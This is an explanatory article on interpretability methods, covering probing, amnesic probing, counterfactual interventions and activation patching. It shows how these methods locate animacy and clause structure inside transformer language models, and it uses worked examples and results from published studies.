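# How activation patching and layer-wise probing locate animacy and syntactic structure in language models

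## What are animacy and clause structure, and what would count as finding them in a model?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work on the inside. Some interpretability researchers study language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, and try to find which parts of a model carry a given piece of linguistic information, such as animacy or clause structure. Animacy is whether an entity counts as alive, sentient or able to act on purpose. Clause structure is how the verbs, subjects and objects of a sentence fit together, including how one clause sits inside another. Although animacy is a matter of meaning, most if not all languages have grammatical structures that interact with it, according to *Effects of Animacy in Grammar and Cognition* (Vihman and Nelson, 2019).

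### Animacy

Linguists usually treat animacy as a ranking. *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures* (Gregorio, Gay and colleagues, 2025) gives its simplest form as human > animate > inanimate, where "animate" covers animals and other non-human living things. An extended version places "I", "we" and "you" above all nouns. In some languages, the ranking determines what is grammatical. Russian has different forms for animate and inanimate direct objects, Navajo speakers must put the more animate noun first, and in Japanese an active verb with an object typically requires an animate subject. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, cites older fieldwork on the Gudandji dialect of Wambaya, an Australian language, in which the plural ending is -man for humans and -ma for other animate beings, while nouns for things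 have no plural ending.

English has very little of this, and nothing in the form of the noun "engineer" sets it apart from "storm". English does have tendencies, several of which Li lists. Speakers prefer "John's book" to "the book of John", and they choose the passive more often when the object is more animate than the subject. Animacy also affects which nouns go with which verbs. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) points out that "photograph" requires a human-like agent (whoever performs the action). Linguists call this requirement a selectional constraint, and it gives a reader of "The bridge was photographed by the" good reason to expect a person next.

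To test how general these tendencies are, Gregorio and colleagues trained language models to label nouns as human, animate or inanimate and applied them to grammatically annotated text in 11 languages, none of which has a hard animacy rule for the properties they measured. In every language, nouns for humans were strongly associated with the agent role, meaning the one doing the action. They also came earlier in the clause on average than nouns for things, though this difference was not statistically significant. Animacy was linked much more weakly to being the grammatical subject, since the subjects of passive verbs had roughly the same mix of animacy as direct objects. Seven of the 11 languages are Indo-European, and the animate label is less reliable than the other two because it covers borderline cases such as plants and microorganisms, on which human annotators and the automatic labels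 agreed least.

It is also somewhat unclear what the animacy ranking measures. In ratings that Li cites, English speakers score animals such as "dog" and "cow" above 95 out of 100 for animacy and "teacher" and "queen" only about 90, whereas humans rank above animals in grammar. And animacy can belong to a word in general or to one particular use of it. Rocks are inanimate, but a rock in a story may talk and fall in love. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) distinguishes these as the type level and the token level.

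Most experiments on models avoid these difficulties by comparing people with things and leaving out everything else. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) count only nouns for people, such as "officer" and "farmer", as animate, because they want to contrast intentional agents with inanimate causes. Their results cover people versus things, events and substances, and don't show whether "dog" would pattern with "farmer" or with "storm".

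### Clause structure

"The storm flooded the bridge" is an active clause. In its passive counterpart, "The bridge was flooded by the storm", the subject is the affected thing (the patient), and the agent or cause appears in an optional phrase with "by".

A relative clause modifies a noun, called its head noun. In "the sandbag that the woman is punching", an example from *Beyond Binary Animacy* (Li, Cong and Francis, 2025), the head noun "sandbag" is the object of "punching", so the clause is an object relative clause. The passive version is "the sandbag that's being punched by the woman". *Beyond Binary Animacy* follows the psycholinguistic convention of calling this an object relative clause too. The label is slightly loose because "sandbag" is now the grammatical subject of the relative clause, though the sandbag is still the thing being punched. Speakers' choice between the two versions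 varies with the animacy of the head noun, so researchers often use the construction to test how animacy affects syntax.

Some verbs take a whole clause as their complement, roughly as other verbs take an object. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, work with three kinds:

- a bare complement, as in "What did she see him eat?", where the second verb has neither a tense nor "to"
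- an infinitival complement, as in "What did she expect him to eat?", which adds the "to" but still no tense
- a finite complement, as in "What did she think he ate?", where the verb is tensed and its subject is "he" instead of "him"

In the theory of grammar that Chen and Chin adopt, the three complements also differ in structure that is not visible in the words. The bare complement is the smallest and the finite one is the largest.

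In all three questions, "what" comes at the front although it is the object of "eat". Linguists call the displaced phrase the filler, the empty position where it is interpreted the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Other constructions have this dependency too, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) also studies fronted phrases ("The bagel, I liked __") and clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate __"), among others. These constructions look different and serve different purposes, but *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) stresses that they obey common restrictions. For instance, English speakers don't ask "What did she meet the man who ate?", because a phrase cannot be moved out of a relative clause. The filler and gap can also be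 many words apart, and early language models that looked only at the last few words could not link them across such distances.

"I know who the man liked" and "I know what the man liked" differ in the animacy of the filler ("who" or "what"), but Boguraev and colleagues note that linguists do not expect this to change the structure. Researchers can therefore vary animacy and structure separately in the same sentence frame.

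### How a transformer completes a sentence

Most models in this research are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design by following a running vector at each position of the text.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. It then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block or MLP. An attention head computes how much weight to give to the current position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. It never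 draws on later positions. The MLP transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other, and its output too gets added. For each position, leaving aside a rescaling step before each block:

state after the layer = state before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every head and MLP contributes by addition, the logits are (again apart from rescaling) a sum with one term per component. This is why it makes sense to measure what a single head or MLP does.

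The prompt "The bridge was inspected by the", from Punzo and colleagues, has six positions if each word is one token. In every layer, the vectors at "The", "bridge" and "was" contain nothing about the inspection, because attention heads cannot read from later positions. At the fourth position, "inspected", heads can bring in information from "bridge" and MLPs can process the combination. But the model predicts the next word from the sixth position, the second "the". MLPs cannot move information between positions, so attention heads must carry whatever the model has computed from "inspected" to that last "the", either directly or through "by". If this works, "engineer" and other nouns for people get higher logits than "storm".

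Researchers usually express the outcome as a logit difference. If "engineer" had a logit of 12 and "storm" one of 9, the difference would be 3, and the model would give "engineer" about 20 times the probability of "storm" (e³ ≈ 20). A single pair of nouns is a poor measure because each noun has its own associations. Punzo and colleagues mention "The ship was maneuvered by the", which may favour "captain" over "lawyer" although both are people. They therefore subtract the average logit of several hundred inanimate nouns from that of several hundred person nouns. A positive result means that the model favours person nouns.

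### Minimal pairs

The vector at the last "the" reflects many things besides the animacy of the next noun, including that the sentence is about a bridge, is passive and is six words long. To isolate one of these, researchers use a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the property under study. The partner of the inspection prompt is "The bridge was flooded by the", where a likely next word is "storm". Since the first three words are the same in both prompts, the activations at those positions are also the same in every layer. The difference that makes the model favour a person in one case and a natural force in the other must therefore be in the last three of the six positions.

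Activation patching needs pairs of prompts that differ before the word the model is asked to predict. BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs for testing grammar, includes "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". Such pairs can be used to check which sentence a model scores higher, but not for patching. As Punzo and colleagues explain, everything before the last word is identical, so there is no difference to transfer between the two runs. They built 20,000 new pairs from the template "The [patient] was [verb] by the", using one language model to suggest the nouns and verbs and another to discard implausible sentences. They kept the 9,532 pairs in which the noun and the verb were each a single token for all four models they studied, so that the positions line up.

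A pair like this is not perfectly minimal. "Inspected" and "flooded" call for different kinds of agent, but they also differ in other ways, since inspecting involves care and flooding involves water. Using many verbs and averaging over many nouns makes it less likely that such incidental differences explain the result, but doesn't rule it out. The pair also concerns the animacy of a noun that has not yet appeared. A model could predict this well and still process the animacy of nouns already in the text differently.

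Clause type is harder to isolate, because changing it in English changes several words at once. The closest pair that Chen and Chin found keeps the main verb the same: "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she expect he ate?". Few verbs allow both clause types. Even in this pair, the pronoun, the tense and the word "to" also change, and any of these could account for a difference in the activations. They therefore added an experiment that keeps the words the same and replaces only the model's internal state at the main verb with the state it would have had with a verb that takes the other clause type.

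### What "the model encodes it at layer 8" can mean

Statements of the form "the model encodes animacy at layer 8" are common, and they can make any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that animacy can be read out of the activations at that layer. Researchers test this by probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict the property from the activations. Success shows that the information is available there, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes clear that the score depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the result as an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use. In the bridge example, the vector at the fourth position surely identifies the word "inspected", and a classifier trained on enough verbs can learn which ones go with people, whether or not the model does.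 *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the more general worry that, because almost everything correlates with something else, nearly every internal state would represent nearly everything if carrying information were enough.

A stronger claim is that changing the information at layer 8 changes what happens in later layers. Researchers test this by replacing an activation with one from another run (activation patching) and measuring the effect on later activations. Chen and Chin do this when they swap the state of the main verb and look at how the model then represents the words of the embedded clause. They say that whether the model's behaviour relies on those representations is a separate question.

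The strongest claim is that the output depends on the information at that layer. Testing this requires measuring the logits. One can patch activations from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run and see whether the logits for nouns naming people rise relative to those for nouns naming things, or remove a component's contribution (ablation) and see whether the preference for people disappears.

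In practice, some of these claims can hold without the others. A change that affects the output must pass through all the later layers, so the strongest claim implies the middle one, except at the last layer, which has no layers after it. A weaker claim does not imply a stronger one. Chen and Chin cite a comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues in which the accuracy of a syntactic probe did not predict how well a model did on grammatical minimal pairs. A failed probe does not refute a causal claim either, since the information may be in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to pick up.

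Some philosophers think that even if the output depends on a state, that is not quite enough to say the state represents animacy. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, developed three criteria for representation in language models, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The first two correspond closely to the weakest and strongest claims above, but the third is new. Suppose the text contains "inspected", but an experimenter gives the relevant state the value it normally has after "flooded", and the model then favours "storm". The state is wrong about the sentence, and this error explains the bad completion. *Language Models as Models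 of Language* suggests the reverse test, which is to find cases where the model makes a mistake, shift the state towards the correct value, and see whether performance improves.

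## What does a layer-by-layer probe show?

A layer-by-layer probe shows at which layers a simple classifier can read a property such as animacy from a model's activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, and experiments that test both in the same model have often produced different results for each.

### Training a probe at every layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know in which layers a model distinguishes animate from inanimate nouns, and has a few thousand sentences with labelled nouns such as "engineer" and "storm". The researcher runs the model on each sentence and saves the residual stream at the noun's position after every layer. If the model splits a noun into several tokens, the researcher can average their vectors, as Chen and Chin do. The researcher then trains a separate classifier on each layer's vectors, tests it on words left out of its training data,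 and plots accuracy against layer.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns a vector h into a probability:

P(animate | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If w·h + b is 0, the probability is 50%; if it is 2, the probability is about 88%. The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The weights define one direction in the space of activations, and the probability depends only on how far each vector extends along it.

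Clause structure needs a different kind of probe, because a parse tree is a set of links between words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) proposed looking for the distance between two words in the tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food" in that order, but the chef was out of food, not the store. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links from it.

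A structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that the distance

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

comes as close as possible to the tree distance for every pair of words u and v. For a small made-up example, let the vectors have three numbers each: (1, 2, 5) for "chef", (2, 2, −3) for "was" and (2, 4, −2) for "store". Let B simply drop the third number.

- "chef" minus "was" is (−1, 0, 8), which B turns into (−1, 0). The squared length is 1, and the tree distance is also 1.
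- "store" minus "was" is (0, 2, 1), which B turns into (0, 2). The squared length is 4, and the tree distance is also 4.
- "chef" minus "store" is (−1, −2, 7), which B turns into (−1, −2). The squared length is 5, but the tree distance is only 3, so training would adjust B to reduce this error.

Without B, the squared distances to "was" would be 65 for "chef" and 5 for "store", which wrongly puts "store" closer. The vectors contain much besides syntax, and B has to filter it out. Real probes map vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a smaller space, which has 64 dimensions in Chen and Chin's work. Researchers turn the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance (a minimum spanning tree). They then count what share of the correct links this tree contains.

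Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and for BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, but not for baselines such as word vectors that ignore context. But the exact scores depend a good deal on the probe's design. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser of the same size. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe did better on a different metric. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy falls when the linked words are far apart or deeply embedded in the tree. Both are often true of embedded clauses, so a low score on them may partly reflect the limits of the probe.

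### What inflates a probe's accuracy

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model does. As long as the vectors preserve the information in the sentence, a powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn any task from them, including one that the model never performs. Often the probe can predict the label from the word's identity alone. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Similarly, if "engineer" occurs fifty times in the probe's training data, always with the label "animate", the probe can label it correctly just by recognising the word.

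Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to test how well a probe can memorise labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only solve it by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

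On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have got most of its real-task score by memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on in the parse tree, the same kind of network did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the part-of-speech network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are a large part of the case for linear probes, although their 71.2% control score shows that they can memorise quite a lot too.

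*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. The vectors contain the word's identity, and the control task requires little else, so it is probably safer to treat the control score as an estimate of how well a probe could do from word identity alone.

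Besides word identity, a probe can use a state's position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, their average lead was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, 0.284, in Llama 3.1 8B.

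Testing a probe on words absent from its training set prevents it from succeeding by memorising words. All sentences with "engineer", for example, go into either the training set or the test set. Verbs need the same split when the probe has to predict from "inspected" or "flooded" whether a person comes next. However, the vector for "farmer" may well resemble the one for "engineer" before the first layer, in which case a probe can classify unseen nouns from these initial vectors alone. That would be evidence that the model encodes animacy for word types, but not evidence of how it processes a noun in context. One remedy is to subtract the initial word vector from the vector at each later layer before training the probe. Another is to choose sentences in which the same word sometimes has the property and sometimes lacks it, such as "rock" used for an ordinary rock and for a character in a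 story who falls in love.

### Reading the curve across layers

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, used a layer-by-layer probe to find where phi-2, a 32-layer model with 2.7 billion parameters, detects that a sentence makes no sense. Their title refers to the N400, a brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a person reads or hears an implausible word. They built 1,520 sentences from one template, half ending in a plausible word ("The baker near the school bakes bread") and half in an implausible one ("The baker near the school bakes sunlight").

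Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen implausible sentence higher than a randomly chosen plausible one (chance is 0.5). AUC was reliably above chance only in layers 18 to 30 (p < 0.01) and peaked at 0.723 in layer 22. They conclude that the signal is absent from the first layers and that the model, somewhat like a human reader, detects the anomaly only after it has processed enough context.

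The experiment doesn't really support the claim about the first layers. An ordinary linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the vector, but this one used only the average of all activations across tokens and dimensions, a single number per sentence and layer. If an implausible word raises some activations and lowers others, that average may not change. The study also contains some evidence of an early difference. In layers 1 to 6, the activations for implausible sentences spread over more dimensions than those for plausible ones, by up to 1.9 dimensions at layer 5, though the paper reports no significance test for this. The probe could also overestimate how much the activations reflect implausibility. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that training and test sentences may share words, and if "sunlight" is a bad ending in both, the probe may detect the word rather than the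 implausibility.

Even with a better probe, the highest-scoring layer is a poor guide to where a model represents something. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better than its second for parts of speech by accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but clearly worse by selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They attribute this to word identity being easier to read from the first layer. The peak can also move when the property changes only slightly. Chen and Chin measured two contrasts between types of embedded clause using the same pair of words, and the two effects peaked at different layers in all 13 of their models. They call reporting only the peak "opportunistic" and instead report the share of layers at which an effect is statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

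Researchers roughly agree that syntax is easiest to read from the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, and the 56 probing studies that named a best location most often named the middle layers. These studies typically describe syntactic information as stronger in those layers but not confined to them, and they differ on where "middle" ends and "upper" begins. This spread is roughly what one would expect, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so information from one layer can remain readable in many later ones. A high probe score at layer 20 therefore doesn't mean that layer 20 computed the syntactic information.

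### Erasing what the probe finds

If a model uses the information that a probe reads, removing it should damage the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it relied on from all the vectors, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

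Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input. The table gives percentages except in the directions column. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
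| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech clearly matter for BERT's word predictions, because deleting information about them does far more damage than deleting random directions. Surprisingly, BERT predicts words slightly better without information about phrase boundaries, even though a probe can detect them well. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion.

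The results at both ends of the table need some caution. To erase grammatical relations, the method deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting that many random ones was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the prediction layer, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information as well. The result for phrase boundaries changes when BERT has to predict hidden words, the task it was trained for. Accuracy on hidden words was 57.7%, and it fell by 0.8 points without phrase starts and 1.5 points without phrase ends. Random deletions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries, but not much at this stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have done most of the processing that uses them.

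LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs far fewer deletions. It relies on the mathematical result that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the property. LEACE calculates the smallest change to the vectors that makes these averages equal, without training a series of probes. It removes only one direction for a property with two values, such as animate and inanimate, and would remove at most 40 for the 41 grammatical relations in the table. Like the older method, it leaves behind any information that only a non-linear classifier could read, and it also removes any part of other properties that lies along the same directions.

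### Shifting BERT's representation of relative clauses

Erasing a property shows whether a model needs it but not whether the model uses it correctly. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, therefore changed the value of a property and checked whether BERT's predictions changed as English grammar requires. Their test sentences were of this kind:

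"The skater that the officers love __ happy."

The missing verb should be "is", because its subject is "the skater". If it were inside the relative clause, its subject would be "the officers" and it should be "are". So if BERT uses the boundary of the relative clause to choose the verb form, changing the missing verb's vector to look as if the verb were inside the clause should produce more errors.

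Ravfogel and colleagues first trained linear probes to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside one. They used the same words in both roles so that the probes couldn't rely on word identity. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense. English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" have the same form in the singular and plural, so the probes were unlikely to learn number by accident. The researchers then used the delete-and-retrain procedure from amnesic probing to find eight directions, w₁ to w₈, at right angles to one another.

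They then split the vector h of the missing verb into its components along these eight directions and a remainder, h_rest. Each component has a sign, positive for "inside" and negative for "outside". Taking each direction to have length 1, the two altered vectors are:

h_inside = h_rest + α(|w₁·h| w₁ + … + |w₈·h| w₈)

h_outside = h_rest − α(|w₁·h| w₁ + … + |w₈·h| w₈)

With α = 1, this just flips any component that has the wrong sign. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, so a component of −1.5 became +6 in the "inside" version. All eight probes then classify the word as inside the clause, while the remainder does not change. They inserted the altered vector at one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured the wrong verb form's share of the total probability of "is" and "are".

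In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the "inside" version increased errors when applied in layers 5 to 8, by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7. The "outside" version reduced errors by at most 2 points, but the error probability was only 8% to begin with. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, it reduced errors by up to 16 points, at layer 6.

The controls largely matched the predictions. Sentences where both nouns were singular or both plural showed no significant change, nor did sentences without a relative clause. Ten sets of random directions produced only very small changes that did not fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT represents relative clauses partly as a general category. In BERT-large, the effect appeared in layers 12 to 17 of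 24.

An ordinary linear probe could tell inside from outside with over 90% accuracy in every layer of BERT-base above the initial word vectors, so the probing curve barely shows that layers 5 to 8 are special.

The other layers may still use the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues say that negative results deserve more caution than positive ones, because the layers above the intervention are non-linear and may transform the altered vector in unexpected ways. They also changed the vector at only one position, so after an early intervention, later layers could recover the correct boundary from the other words. An intervention in the last layers may come after BERT has already determined the verb form. With large shifts (α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, α = 6), errors began to rise even in the control sentences, perhaps because such vectors are unlike anything BERT normally produces.

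### Do models with better probe scores have better grammar?

After 2021, much of the work moved from BERT to larger models, and researchers could compare many at once. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters to see whether those whose parse trees a probe recovers best also do best on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs. For each model, they trained a structural probe and two variants on parsed newspaper text, then applied the best layer's probe to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. They first subtracted the initial word vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning.

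The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). It explained almost none of the variation for filler-gap dependencies and subject-verb agreement, where syntax would be expected to matter most. The exception was agreement between words like "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, which two of the three probes predicted. But a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained to recover facts about word meaning, unrelated to sentence structure, predicted scores on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation like this can arise without any syntactic explanation.

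Many links in a parse tree are irrelevant to a given minimal pair, so Agarwal and colleagues also tested single links, such as the one between a subject and its verb. On four difficult test sets, they checked whether the probe found the link in the same sentences where the model preferred the grammatical version. On three of the four, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models.

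This is good evidence against using probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence about whether models use parse trees, because Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models. A model could rely on the structure that the probe detects and still get a minimal pair wrong because of, say, a strong association between two words. Ravfogel and colleagues' results are compatible with theirs. Information about clause boundaries affected BERT's verb forms in some layers, but the probe's accuracy did not indicate which layers.

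*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to recognise grammatical sentences without using a parse tree. It then compared the probe's score with the model's own probabilities as ways of choosing the better sentence in a minimal pair. In small models the probe did worse, by up to 13.4%, but the gap shrank with model size, and at best the probe was 6.89% ahead. In some larger models, the activations therefore distinguish good sentences from bad ones better than the output probabilities do. This is a further sign that a model's activations can contain information that its behaviour doesn't fully reflect, although the results varied a lot between grammatical phenomena.

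Graichen and colleagues find a similar mismatch across the literature. Of 147 studies that used probing, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and this rate varied little between phenomena. Behavioural tests, by contrast, show that models handle some phenomena clearly better than others. Publication bias may have inflated the 85% figure, since positive results are easier to publish.

Probing has become less common, perhaps because its limits are now better known. The survey includes 27 probing studies on BERT-like models from 2022 and 11 from 2023. It classes 140 of the 337 articles as mechanistic, meaning that they examine a model's internal workings, but many of these only observe activations. By its count, just 19% of studies intervene on the model.

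## How do activation patching and ablation work?

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal activations with the value it has on a different prompt. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. After either change, researchers run the rest of the model as usual and measure how the output differs. Ravfogel and colleagues also changed activations in their experiment on relative clauses, but along directions taken from trained probes. Patching needs no probe because the other prompt supplies the new values.

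### Patching one activation

One of Punzo and colleagues' minimal pairs is "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The "examined" prompt calls for a person, such as "doctor", and the "blinded" prompt for a thing or event, such as "explosion". Here "examined" is the clean prompt and "blinded" the corrupted one, though these are only labels and there is nothing wrong with the corrupted sentence. The usual procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, has three runs:

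1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored clean value. The model computes everything after that point from the new value. Record the logit difference again.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every layer, position and head of interest. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so testing every head at each of the six positions takes 864 patched runs for one pair of prompts.

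To compare patches, researchers express the result as a share of the gap between the two prompts:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference between person nouns and thing nouns is +1.0 on the clean prompt and −0.6 on the corrupted one. If patching one MLP at the verb raises the difference to +0.6, the normalised effect is (0.6 + 0.6) / (1.0 + 0.6) = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and a negative effect means it pushed the model further towards thing nouns.

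Some results are certain in advance. The first three words are the same in both prompts, so patching there always gives 0. Patching the residual stream at the verb before the first layer is equivalent to typing "examined" instead of "blinded", so it gives 1. Patching it at the last "the" after the final layer also gives 1, because the model makes its prediction from that vector. The results in between show which layers contain the attention heads that carry the information from the verb to the last "the". Across those layers, the effect of patching at the verb falls and the effect of patching at the last "the" rises.

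The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through something in between. For instance, a drug may affect patients' health directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which they take aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or attention head as the thing in between. In their main example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by activation patching, which meant keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the value it has with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" in the prompt and held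 the neuron at its value for "nurse".

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of swap, which they called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network's internal states play the roles that a hypothesised algorithm gives them. Meng and colleagues introduced "causal tracing" in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of writing a second prompt.

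### Patching in the other direction

Researchers can also run the model on the clean prompt, insert an activation from the corrupted run, and check whether the preference for people disappears. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising. They call the reverse denoising, where clean activations are patched into the corrupted run. They use a simple circuit to show that the two methods can identify different components.

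Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. C may turn on only when both inputs are on (AND), or when at least one is on (OR).

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: clean A into the corrupted run (A on, B off) | C stays off, so no effect | C turns on, so the behaviour returns |
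| Noising: corrupted A into the clean run (A off, B on) | C turns off, so the behaviour is lost | C stays on, so no effect |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, and patching C always has an effect. A researcher who patches one component at a time therefore misses A and B when denoising an AND circuit or noising an OR circuit. Both kinds of circuit occur in transformers. If two heads each carry the verb's meaning to the last "the", they form an OR circuit, and noising only one may make it seem that neither matters. In some models, other heads take over a damaged head's role.

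A successful denoising patch shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a successful noising patch shows that it is necessary to maintain it. Neither implies the other, as the table shows, and both hold only relative to the rest of the run. The victim prompts share their grammar, so the patched model still has what it needs to recognise a passive sentence and predict a noun after "by the". Patching will not find the components that do this, however important they are, because their activations are much the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the answer a country.

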